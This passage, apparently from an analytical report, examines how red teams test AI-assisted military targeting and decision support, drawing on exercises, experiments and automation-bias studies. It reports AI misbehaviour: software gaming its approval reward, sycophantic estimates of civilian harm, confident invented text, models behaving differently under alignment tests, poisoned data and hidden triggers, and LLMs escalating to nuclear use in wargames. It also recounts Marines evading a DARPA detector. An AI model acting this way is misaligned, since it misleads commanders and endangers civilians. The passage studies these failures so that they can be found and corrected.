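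Kernan also explained that the real ships had to keep to approved sea lanes and that the simulation moved its ships to match. This put the fleet close to the shore, when the Navy would normally have kept it over the horizon. Technicians had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences, which had begun firing at civilian traffic. Because of another fault in the models, the naval officer later removed every hit by an air-launched missile, which took only one cruiser off the list of losses. But this correction did not account for the fleet's position, so the losses are weak evidence of how a real fleet would have fared.

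Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, argued that Van Riper had confused an opposing force, which fights Blue, with a red team, which attacks the concept from the day someone starts writing it. Cash also said that chemical weapons made no sense for the character the organisers had created, but according to Van Riper's report, the character would use them if Blue invaded the mainland.

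The two sides mostly agree about what the organisers did but disagree about what the experiment could still test afterwards. A scripted enemy is enough to test whether a commander can plan from an aircraft, and Kernan said of one raid that the organisers cared more about the planning than about who won. But the hypothesis was about beating a determined enemy, and Blue didn't face one after 29 July. Its later victories are therefore not evidence for the hypothesis, whatever the organisers intended. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* nevertheless calls the event the most "extensive and realistic assessment" of its concepts to date. Kernan was more cautious at the briefing, and held back both the net assessment and the method of planning by effects for more work.

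The most useful result came before the scripting and does not depend on how many ships sank. Blue had information pointing to Red's attack, but its staff did not expect it. Cash, who could see both sides, knew that Red was about to attack and watched Blue's staff fail to notice. Blue's commander had begun to suspect an attack after talking to other commanders, but the staff relied on the net assessment, which Cash said had "obviously" failed. Van Riper found that a summary in Blue's files, dated 15 July, had described Red's flights as consistent with training for a simultaneous missile attack on a valuable ship.

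### The Marines and the cardboard box

J9901 and Millennium Challenge were enormous, but a free opponent can also be a group of eight Marines. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes such a test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), summarised in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. DARPA was developing software to warn a squad of approaching people. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data, and on the seventh day they tried to touch the sensor without being detected.

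All eight Marines succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one approached behind a small fir tree. Scharre explains that the software had learned to recognise people walking, and the Marines did not look like people walking. They did not need to know how the model worked, and a technical red team that started from the code might well have taken longer to think of hiding under a box.

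In *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), DARPA told Business Insider that this was an early prototype and that detection exceeded expectations in the next experiment, in a far harder environment. Scharre also warned against treating the result as a measure of what AI could do in 2023, and it is much weaker evidence about AI in 2026. The result shows how quickly untrained attackers can find a gap in a model's training. It doesn't show how the squad would have fared with the detector, since a sentry next to the sensor would have heard the Marines giggling.

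### Army exercises in 2026

In 2026 the US Army pitted whole units that used AI against live opponents. In April, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division fought the resident opposing force at a training centre in Louisiana. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) reports that the brigade's software processed more than 25,000 battlefield reports in ten days. Language models helped the staff issue a warning order, the early notice of a mission, in under half an hour. The battalions had their defensive orders 72 hours ahead, and their defence held against three chemical attacks and an attempted breach by robots.

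The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, credited AI with freeing up time to rehearse. That is plausible, but no similar brigade fought the same opponent without AI for comparison, and Bell's brigade also had 228 attack drones. According to DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put 'steel' between soldiers and the breach* (2026), the staff used AI to check courses of action for weaknesses but not to write them, because Bell thought language models do not understand three-dimensional space. Neither account describes the opposing force inserting false reports among the 25,000, which would have been a harder test of the software.

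The next month, the 4th Infantry Division tested a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, which uses data and AI to speed up command. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* (2026) describes the exercise, Ivy Mass, from the red cell's side. Red had 11 cyber teams and a dozen high-powered jammers. Their effects were real except for the GPS interference, which was a substitute because jamming GPS is restricted inside the United States.

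Red did best when it jammed the division's communications only partly. The soldiers thought they had an ordinary fault and kept troubleshooting, so they did not switch on the equipment that would have detected the jamming. Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, considered this more useful than shutting the network down, because a brigade that knows it has lost its network finds ways around the problem. A technical test that measured only how much traffic each jammer stopped would have ranked the full shutdown higher. The Army expects new algorithms in the system to distinguish jamming from faults, but the next opponent can then try to deceive those algorithms too.

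In July the same division took the prototype to the National Training Center in California for Project Convergence Capstone 6. More than 8,500 soldiers spent ten days there against the centre's resident enemy, the Blackhorse regiment, according to DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026). *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that simulation added forces to both sides and that more than 100 assessors recorded the results. The officer in charge of the simulation hoped to have a better model of non-kinetic effects, such as jamming, by the next experiment. Afterwards the division's commander called the system "functional but not optimized", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*.

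It is harder to judge how much freedom Blackhorse had. Cash, a former commander of the centre, said in 2002 that its opposing soldiers could act freely but that their commander had to create set conditions for the unit in training. The published accounts of the 2026 exercises also give no error rate for the AI, so they are better evidence of whether units could fight with these systems than of how often the software was wrong.

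### Conditions for a useful test

Red needs the freedom to do whatever would hurt the concept most, and the organisers need to record every limit on that freedom and the reason for it. When live troops must keep to a timetable, the organisers can let Red play freely in a simulation before the live event. Kernan preferred simulation for much of this work because organisers can stop it, reset it and run it again. If Red wins on the first day, they can keep that result on record and start another trial.

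Sandoz recommends involving Red while the organisers are still designing the scenario. Otherwise Red may discover on the first morning that the simulation has no towns to hide in. The Defense Science Board warns that many organisations call in a red team only after they have spent too much to change direction easily. It also warns that heavy-handed criticism too early can make a promising idea look like a failure. J9901's transparent war games were a sensible compromise, since they exposed the concept to an opponent while it was still easy to change.

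Observers have to record what the players think as well as what they do. J9901 had assessors watch both sides to see how each change of tactics affected the other side's thinking, and Sandoz advises interviewing players after every trial. At Ivy Mass, a network log could have shown that messages were not arriving, but not that the soldiers blamed a fault rather than jamming. Without knowing that, the Army might have bought stronger radios when it needed to teach soldiers to suspect jamming sooner.

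The organisers also need several trials, preferably with different players. Suppose that Blue finds 8 of 20 launchers in its first trial and 14 in its fourth. Its new procedures may be better, or the players may have got used to the simulation and to Red's habits. To find out, the organisers could give the new procedures to a fresh Blue team that has practised on the simulation but never met this Red. If the fresh team also finds about 14, the new procedures probably explain the improvement, but if it finds 8, the first team's experience probably does. An event on the scale of Millennium Challenge is too expensive to repeat like this, so organisers have to make most of these comparisons in smaller trials.

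### What an adaptive opponent cannot find

Even a good test of this kind can miss rare model errors, just as random trials can. A fault that affects one report in 100,000 would have only about a 22 per cent chance of appearing among the 25,000 that the brigade in Louisiana processed. If it did appear, somebody would have to notice it while fighting a battle, and Red would have no reason to point it out.

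A simulation cannot reveal some errors. J9901's sensors had only the weaknesses that its programmers gave them, so nobody could have fooled them with a cardboard box unless a programmer had anticipated that trick. The same problem can affect the simulated enemy. In Millennium Challenge, the people who modelled Red's communications assumed that once Blue destroyed Red's network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper's staff had to explain that Red planned to use couriers.

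Other failures occur without enemy action. A database goes out of date over months, so an exercise lasting days or weeks may not reveal the problem. A tired officer may approve a bad nomination that Red did nothing to cause, and the players may attribute the mistake to Red's cunning. Red also fights within the scenario it is given, so it will not expose a false belief about an ally that the scenario treats as fact, as Gerber pointed out about wargames.

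## How decisions made with AI go wrong

A decision made with AI can go wrong at several steps, often without any enemy action. Sensors and people collect data, a model turns the data into a recommendation, a screen displays it, and an officer accepts or rejects it, usually against a deadline. Each step has its own failure modes, which are ways the system, the person or the two together produce a bad result. The table illustrates each one with a case from the example cell.

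| Step | Failure mode | Example | Does it need an adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Stale or missing data | Drones rarely fly over the southern valley | No, but an enemy could hide there |
| Model | Use outside the conditions of training | Software trained on summer images searches a snowfield | No, but an enemy could wait for snow |
| Model | Wrong quantity optimised | The software favours targets that officers approve easily | No, but an enemy could supply easy decoys |
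| Draft | Confident but false text | A draft cites a report that does not support it | No, but an enemy could plant a false claim |
| Draft | Options too alike | Every course of action uses the same road | No, but an enemy could mine that road |
| Display | Uncertainty lost in display | A 60% guess and a 99% identification get the same symbol | No |
| Officer | Automation bias | An officer approves a target because the software chose it | No, but it helps false targets through |
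| Officer | Haste | An officer has four minutes for a 12-minute check | No, but an enemy could flood the cell with decoys |
| Upkeep | Changed behaviour after an update | A new version misses launchers that the old one found | No, but an enemy could tamper with the update |
| Any | Poisoned data, false inputs or hidden triggers | A forged report becomes a target | Yes |

Two policy analyses cover most of this list. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote its 2025 analysis for commanders and grouped the risks under scope (what the system is for), data (whether the training data support its conclusions), and human-machine interaction (how well the people and the software work as a team). In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways address the Pentagon and point out that its main directive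 on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets.

Their memo separates technical from institutional failures. The technical ones are sabotage and misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its operators intend. The institutional ones include automation bias and deskilling, in which staff lose the ability to do the work without the software. Researchers have observed the technical failures in experiments, and the memo argues that they could plausibly occur in operations, but it does not count how often they have.

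### From the data to a recommendation

Armed forces have little data about combat, and sensors cover some places better than others. CSET adds that commanders struggle to get accurate data even about their own forces. Suppose the example cell's drones spend twice as long over the north of its area as over the south. The software will probably nominate more targets in the north. Even if every nomination is correct, the map could mislead an officer into thinking that the enemy has concentrated there.

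Good data can also stop matching the world. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind CSET's analysis, warns that models tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training. A model that learned to recognise flooded buildings from overhead images of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Operators don't always notice such a decline. The example cell's officers would probably notice if the software began nominating haystacks, but would be less likely to notice if it stopped nominating a new type of launcher.

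A model may also become good at the wrong task. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of software that learns to put easily confirmed, low-value targets ahead of valuable ones. This could happen in the example cell if the supplier rewarded the software for each nomination an officer approved. An officer can confirm a lorry parked in the open within 12 minutes, but a hidden headquarters takes longer, so the software would score better by nominating more lorries. The approval rate might rise from 90 to 97 per cent while the targets became less useful, and anyone who watched only that rate would think the software had improved.

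The memo also warns of sycophancy, in which a model gives its users the answer they want. A staff eager to carry out a strike, for example, might get an estimate of civilian harm that is too low. The memo also gives the example of a model rewarded for decisions that fit existing doctrine, which may do badly against an enemy who fights in ways the doctrine does not account for.

CSET warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and invent justifications for it. A hurried reader cannot easily tell from the wording, because a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) considers accuracy alone an insufficient test of such tools, and cites evidence from aerial monitoring that models can make overconfident errors and draw conclusions their inputs do not support. A common remedy is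 to retrieve relevant passages from approved documents and add them to the model's input. This makes invented claims less common, but an officer still has to read the passage to check whether it supports the claim.

### Courses of action in seconds

In 2025, the US Air Force tested AI-drafted courses of action in a series of trials called DASH. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in the second trial, human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude said that not all of the AI's options would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software as about as accurate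 as the humans after only two weeks of development. Both accounts can be true, because some of the humans' plans may not have worked either.

In the third trial, six companies and an Air Force team supplied tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were viable and tactically valid. The tools could produce theirs in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and valid. The organisers saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output).

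Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, qualified the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the tools worked from the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, but the company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could use them. Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

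Weather had caused trouble in the second trial, but the simulation in the third did not fully include it. Staff added it by hand through events such as an airfield closure. The 97 per cent score is therefore weak evidence that the tool would choose the right sensor in fog. It is also the best score among several tools, and neither account gives the others. Still, the trial is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can help inexperienced people with an unfamiliar problem under pressure, and staffs in wartime face many such problems.

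The volume of output also makes it slow to check. In the second trial, two suppliers each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 for each problem. If 97 per cent of those 300 were sound, nine would be unsound, and the number would rise to 90 if only 70 per cent were sound. An officer who spent one minute on each option would need five hours to read all 300, so a headquarters that can draft options in seconds saves less time than the drafting speed suggests.

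### Options that leave something out

A commander given three hundred courses of action may still have little choice if they all approach through the same valley. When the workflow has already narrowed the options in this way, the commander never sees the better alternative. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander can see several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. The article blames institutions that value speed and apparent certainty over deliberation, so a more accurate model might not help.

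*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found that three AI models playing national leaders never chose to make a concession, even when they were losing. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, which lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of these actions were concessions, some of them minor. The mildest action that any model chose was a return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

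| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 sides, counting both sides of a match against itself, so 7 per cent is a single case. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from a random accident that the game added to an already extreme choice, while Gemini deliberately chose its only all-out war.

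GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

No people played the same crises, so the results cannot show that human leaders would have conceded more. The models also played leaders rather than advising a staff, and newer models have since replaced all three. For a headquarters that uses a model to draft courses of action, the models' failure to use the available concessions is probably more relevant than their nuclear strikes. A commander who wants an option to back down may have to ask for it explicitly or have an officer write it.

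Payne recounts that an earlier study by Rivera and colleagues (2024) also found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with human experts in a wargame about a US-China crisis. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just to give the team's decision.

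That sensitivity makes any single result hard to generalise. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which compared the legal and civilian-harm risks of three models' choices, acknowledges that its scenario, prompts and list of permitted actions probably influenced the results substantially. A headquarters would learn more from testing a model on its own plans, with its own instructions, than from a published escalation rate.

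### Uncertainty that the screen hides

Suppose the example cell's software scores each nomination. On a typical day, 200 of the 300 nominations are 99 per cent likely to be right, and the other 100 are 96 per cent likely. The cell should expect 2 + 4 = 6 wrong nominations. If the screen marks all 300 with the same red symbol, the officers have no reason to treat them differently, and each nomination gets 12 minutes.

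If the screen showed the scores, the officers could spend 24 minutes on each of the 100 doubtful nominations and six on each of the others. The total would still be 3,600 minutes, but two-thirds of the time would go to the group that contains two-thirds of the errors. This works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about four in every hundred nominations scored at 96 per cent are wrong. Badly calibrated scores could lead the officers to spend the extra time on the wrong nominations.

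Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect software. Probasco and colleagues compare it to tossing a coin, where many tosses can establish that the coin is fair but not how the next one will land. A forecast that gives the enemy a 60 per cent chance of using the northern bridge may be the best possible. If the map shows that forecast as one large arrow across the bridge, the staff may forget to prepare for the 40 per cent chance that the enemy won't use it.

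### Whether people trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. If the example cell's officers rejected 5 per cent of the 294 daily sound nominations, the force would lose about 15 real targets each day.

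*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

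People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time, and more often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. Among people who received AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

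But a changed answer is not necessarily a sign of automation bias, since some of the advice was correct. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

To study the effect of wrong advice directly, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. Those shares include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, the estimates were 8.3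 and 18.2 per cent.

The cadets had also scored higher during practice, with 77 per cent correct against the public's 52 per cent, but the gap remained after adjusting for practice scores. Military training may explain the gap. The timing may also explain it, since the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far more people had used AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure probably exaggerates aversion to AI advice, because it seems to include people who kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed. The paper describes keeping only rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but the number of rounds suggests that the others were counted too. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and 44 per cent of all rounds carried AI advice, so about 519 easier rounds would have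 carried advice before any were excluded, and the analysis counts 516.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, reports a later, more realistic test. The team built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

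In an Australian experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers 12 video clips each and asked them to decide whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels that imitated an AI system's, and others had none. The labels made no detectable difference to the decisions, for better or worse, apparently because the trainees trusted their own eyes. The example cell's officers are less able to rely on their own observation, because they often see only the images and reports that the software has already used.

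These results are good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. They are weaker evidence about routine work, because none of the accounts describes people checking dozens of nominations a day for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A short experiment may end before people get into the habit of relying on the system.

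A reader of Schneier's blog contrasted the Israeli result with reports that operators in Gaza approved targets nominated by Lavender, an Israeli system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such hasty approvals are probably wrong, and attribute the way Israel used the system to the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept. They add that an order to trust software more than its accuracy warrants can cause the same errors as automation bias. In that case, commanders would have to change the order as well as train operators to be more sceptical.

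### Haste

Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This matters even when the software is accurate. Suppose that 2 per cent of the example cell's nominations are wrong, and that its six officers catch 80 per cent of the errors when they have 12 minutes for each check. The commander then asks the same officers for 900 nominations a day, which leaves four minutes for each check. Suppose that they now catch only 40 per cent of the errors.

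| | 300 nominations a day | 900 nominations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each check | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Wrong nominations (2%) | 6 | 18 |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 40% |
| Errors that get through | 1.2 a day | 10.8 a day |

Nine times as many errors get through, because three times as many reach the officers, who miss three times as large a share of them. A test of the model alone would not reveal this, because its accuracy is 98 per cent in both cases. Sound nominations also rise from 294 to 882, so a commander who counts only targets would consider the result a great success.

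With four-minute checks, the software's error rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.22 per cent to bring the errors back to 1.2 a day. The commander could instead assign 18 officers. Both catch rates are invented, and a real cell would have to measure its own.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting process, with a named person accountable for each engagement. If the example cell handled 900 nominations a day, it could record a review of each one and still let 10.8 errors through. The rule would need a minimum time for each check or a limit on the number of nominations. Commanders could set such a limit under CSET's advice to decide in advance when and where a unit may use the software.

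Speed can also do harm when every target is lawful. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. The law permits strikes on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often attacked fewer than the law allowed, partly because they could not find or attack them all. Shereshevsky worries that AI removes this practical limit, but describes the argument as theoretical and asks whether armies would have caused similar destruction without AI.

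### What AI support has improved

A fair comparison has to include the mistakes people make without AI. Suppose the six officers could find 60 targets a day by hand and got 3 per cent of them wrong. That would be 1.8 errors a day, more than the 1.2 that get through when they check 300 AI nominations with 12 minutes for each. On these invented figures, the software gives the force nearly five times as many sound targets with fewer mistakes, provided the workload is not tripled.

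The best-known real example is the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine data and speed up targeting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. This is strong evidence that the system saved labour, but it does not show whether the smaller team chose more wrong targets than the larger one.

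Practitioners also report benefits in combat. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the war with Iran (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). A commander is well placed to know what a tool did, but nobody can observe how many aircraft would have been lost without it. Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence official, said that automated target recognition had "really earned its place", but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*).

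Ignoring a machine's correct output can also be fatal. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### When an update changes the system

Suppliers regularly change their models, and a small change can have a large effect. In the Air Force's second trial, one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. A bad adjustment could presumably lower it just as quickly.

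An update can do harm even when it makes the model more accurate. Suppose a new version halves the error rate of the example cell's software, from 2 to 1 per cent. The old version often mistook farm buildings for depots, and the officers had learned to double-check for this. The new version makes different mistakes, so the officers catch only 50 per cent of them instead of 80. Of 300 nominations a day, three are now wrong instead of six, but 1.5 get through instead of 1.2. The update would reduce the number of bad targets only if the officers caught more than 60 per cent of the new errors.

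Changing to another supplier could alter the advice even more. In Payne's crisis games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's highest escalation per game had a median of 175 on a scale that ended at 1,000, while Claude Sonnet 4's median was around 850. A staff used to one model's caution could misread the other's drafts for weeks.

Test scores may not reveal the change, because models can behave differently under test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports one such difference. CSET recommends that units recertify regularly and share performance data with the software's evaluators. The example cell could do this by running both versions on last month's nominations and showing the officers every case where their outputs differ, so that the officers learn where the new version goes wrong before they rely on it.

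## What each kind of red team misses

A headquarters that can run only one kind of test needs to know which failures that test would probably miss. The table compares an analytic review, a technical attack and a test with an adaptive opponent across the failure modes of AI-assisted decisions. Stale records and gaps in coverage have separate rows, as do false inputs and poisoned training data, because a team can be good at finding one of a pair and bad at finding the other. The last row covers a failure in which the output contains no error.

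| Failure mode | Analytic review | Technical attack | Test with an adaptive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale records | Likely to find | May find | Likely to miss |
| Gaps in sensor coverage | May find | May find | Likely to find |
| Use outside the conditions of training | May find | Likely to find | May find |
| Wrong quantity optimised | May find | Likely to miss | May find |
| Confident but false text | May find | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
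| Options too alike | Likely to find | Likely to miss | May find |
| Uncertainty lost in display | Likely to miss | Likely to miss | May find |
| Automation bias | May find | May find | May find |
| Haste | Likely to find | Likely to miss | Likely to find |
| Changed behaviour after an update | May find | May find | Likely to miss |
| False inputs from an enemy | May find | Likely to find | Likely to find |
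| Poisoned training data or hidden triggers | Likely to miss | May find | Likely to miss |
| Correct output put to a poor use | Likely to find | Likely to miss | May find |

The ratings are reasoned judgements, because nobody seems to have had all three kinds of team examine the same concept and counted what each found. They assume a competent team with the usual access and a week or two to work. "Likely to find" means the team would probably notice that the concept is vulnerable to the failure, but would not necessarily find every instance.

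An analytic team can find stale records without touching the software, by asking who updates the database and how often. Exercises are usually too short to reveal stale records. Gaps in coverage are easier for a red cell to find, because it needs somewhere to hide and will look for valleys that the drones rarely visit.

Technical teams do well when they can vary the software's input and see failures in its output. The volunteers who tried the military's medical chatbots found hundreds of possible problems this way. In the rush of an exercise, participants would probably miss false text.

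An analytic team can find haste simply by dividing the officers' hours by the number of nominations. An adaptive opponent can expose that haste by flooding the cell with decoys. A technical team that plants 20 forged reports over ten days barely changes the officers' pace because it adds so little work.

Neither an analytic nor a technical red team is likely to find that software optimises the wrong quantity, that its display leaves out uncertainty, that officers trust it too readily (automation bias), that an update has changed its behaviour, or that its training data has been poisoned. All but the poisoning can happen without an enemy. Automation bias and the loss of uncertainty arise in how the software's output is shown and read, which neither team usually examines. The analytic team reads the written concept and may never use the software. It may suspect automation bias, but it cannot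 tell from reading whether officers catch 80 per cent of the software's errors or 40. The technical team sees how officers handle its own forgeries, which may look quite unlike the software's ordinary mistakes.

### When an analytic team accepts the model's output

Gerber describes three sources of bad plans that red teams look for: planners' biases, blind spots between parts of an organisation, and assumptions nobody has evaluated. AI can make all three worse, because a model may carry biases from its training data, staff may be unable to see how it reached an answer, and its confident conclusions may rest on untested assumptions. Gerber concludes that checking assumptions matters more once a staff uses AI. That seems right for assumptions somebody can state, but no planner can write down a learned model's assumptions for the team to examine.

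A team may therefore treat the model's output as one more fact, and the team's methods can then give it too much weight. Suppose the example cell's red team uses analysis of competing hypotheses to decide whether a building is a depot or a school. The database describes a depot, and the software has nominated the building as one. Two informants of middling credibility have seen children there.

| Evidence | Weight | Depot | School |
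|---|---|---|---|
| The database describes a depot | 2 × 2 | 0 | −4 |
| The software nominated a depot | 2 × 2 | 0 | −4 |
| The first informant saw children | 1 × 2 | −2 | 0 |
| The second informant saw children | 1 × 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | −4 | −8 |

The depot looks like the better explanation. But if the software relied on the same database record, the first two rows are one piece of evidence counted twice. Without the second row, the hypotheses tie at −4 and the team would ask for a new image. The matrix works as designed either way, so the team would notice the mistake only by asking what the software had used.

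Most analytic techniques are also designed to counter human weaknesses. Unsigned cards and a rule that the junior officer speaks first make it easier to disagree with a colonel, but they don't help when everyone in the room believes the same error because they read it on the same screen. A premortem collects the failures that participants can imagine, and few staff officers would imagine image software failing on one kind of roof at one angle of the sun. Looking for words such as "typically" may also work less well on a language model's draft, because its assumptions can be worded as flatly as facts.

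### When a technical team accepts the mission

A technical team usually takes its objective from the system's owner and the procedures from the written concept. If the objective is to get one false target past the officers, the team has no reason to ask whether striking 300 real ones would help win the war.

The 2026 US campaign against Iran illustrates what a technical red team can miss. Former officials think the AI systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argued that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war went on. A technical red team could have passed every part of the targeting system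 without raising Feldstein's objection.

Others judge the campaign more favourably. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, cites the same commander's statement that American forces achieved their military objectives in under 40 days. The disagreement is about the purpose of the strikes, which is a question for an analytic red team.

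Technical teams also look for routes that an attacker could take, so they can miss serious errors that involve no attacker. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, reports on a human-produced analysis that relied on false claims from an AI model. If the analyst had permission to use the model, a technical team attacking the network would have found nothing to report. An analytic team might have caught the error by tracing each claim to its source, if the analysis disclosed its sources.

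A clean technical result can also go out of date quickly. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out that Pentagon policy now calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release. In May the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply such models to its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry find no matching growth in staff or facilities for evaluation. A red team that spent three weeks on one model could finish its report shortly before the headquarters replaced that model.

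### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American air defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The case shows how such mistakes can happen when a crew has about a minute to decide whether to trust the system. It is not evidence about learned models, because Patriot's software followed criteria that people had written.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, describes how a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence,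 within their rules of engagement, and killed both men in the Tornado.

That shootdown did not prevent another. Eleven days later, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as The Register (2004) recounts.

The British inquiry found several contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), the minister who presented it, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The table sorts the main factors by whether anyone could have known about them before the Tornado was lost. The last two columns are judgements based on the inquiry's account.

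| Factor | Knowable beforehand? | Team best placed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The software's criteria covered missiles from all over the world and were too broad for Iraq | Yes, by comparing them with Iraq's weapons | Technical, if it tested for false alarms |
| The Army trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Yes, from the training programme | Analytic |
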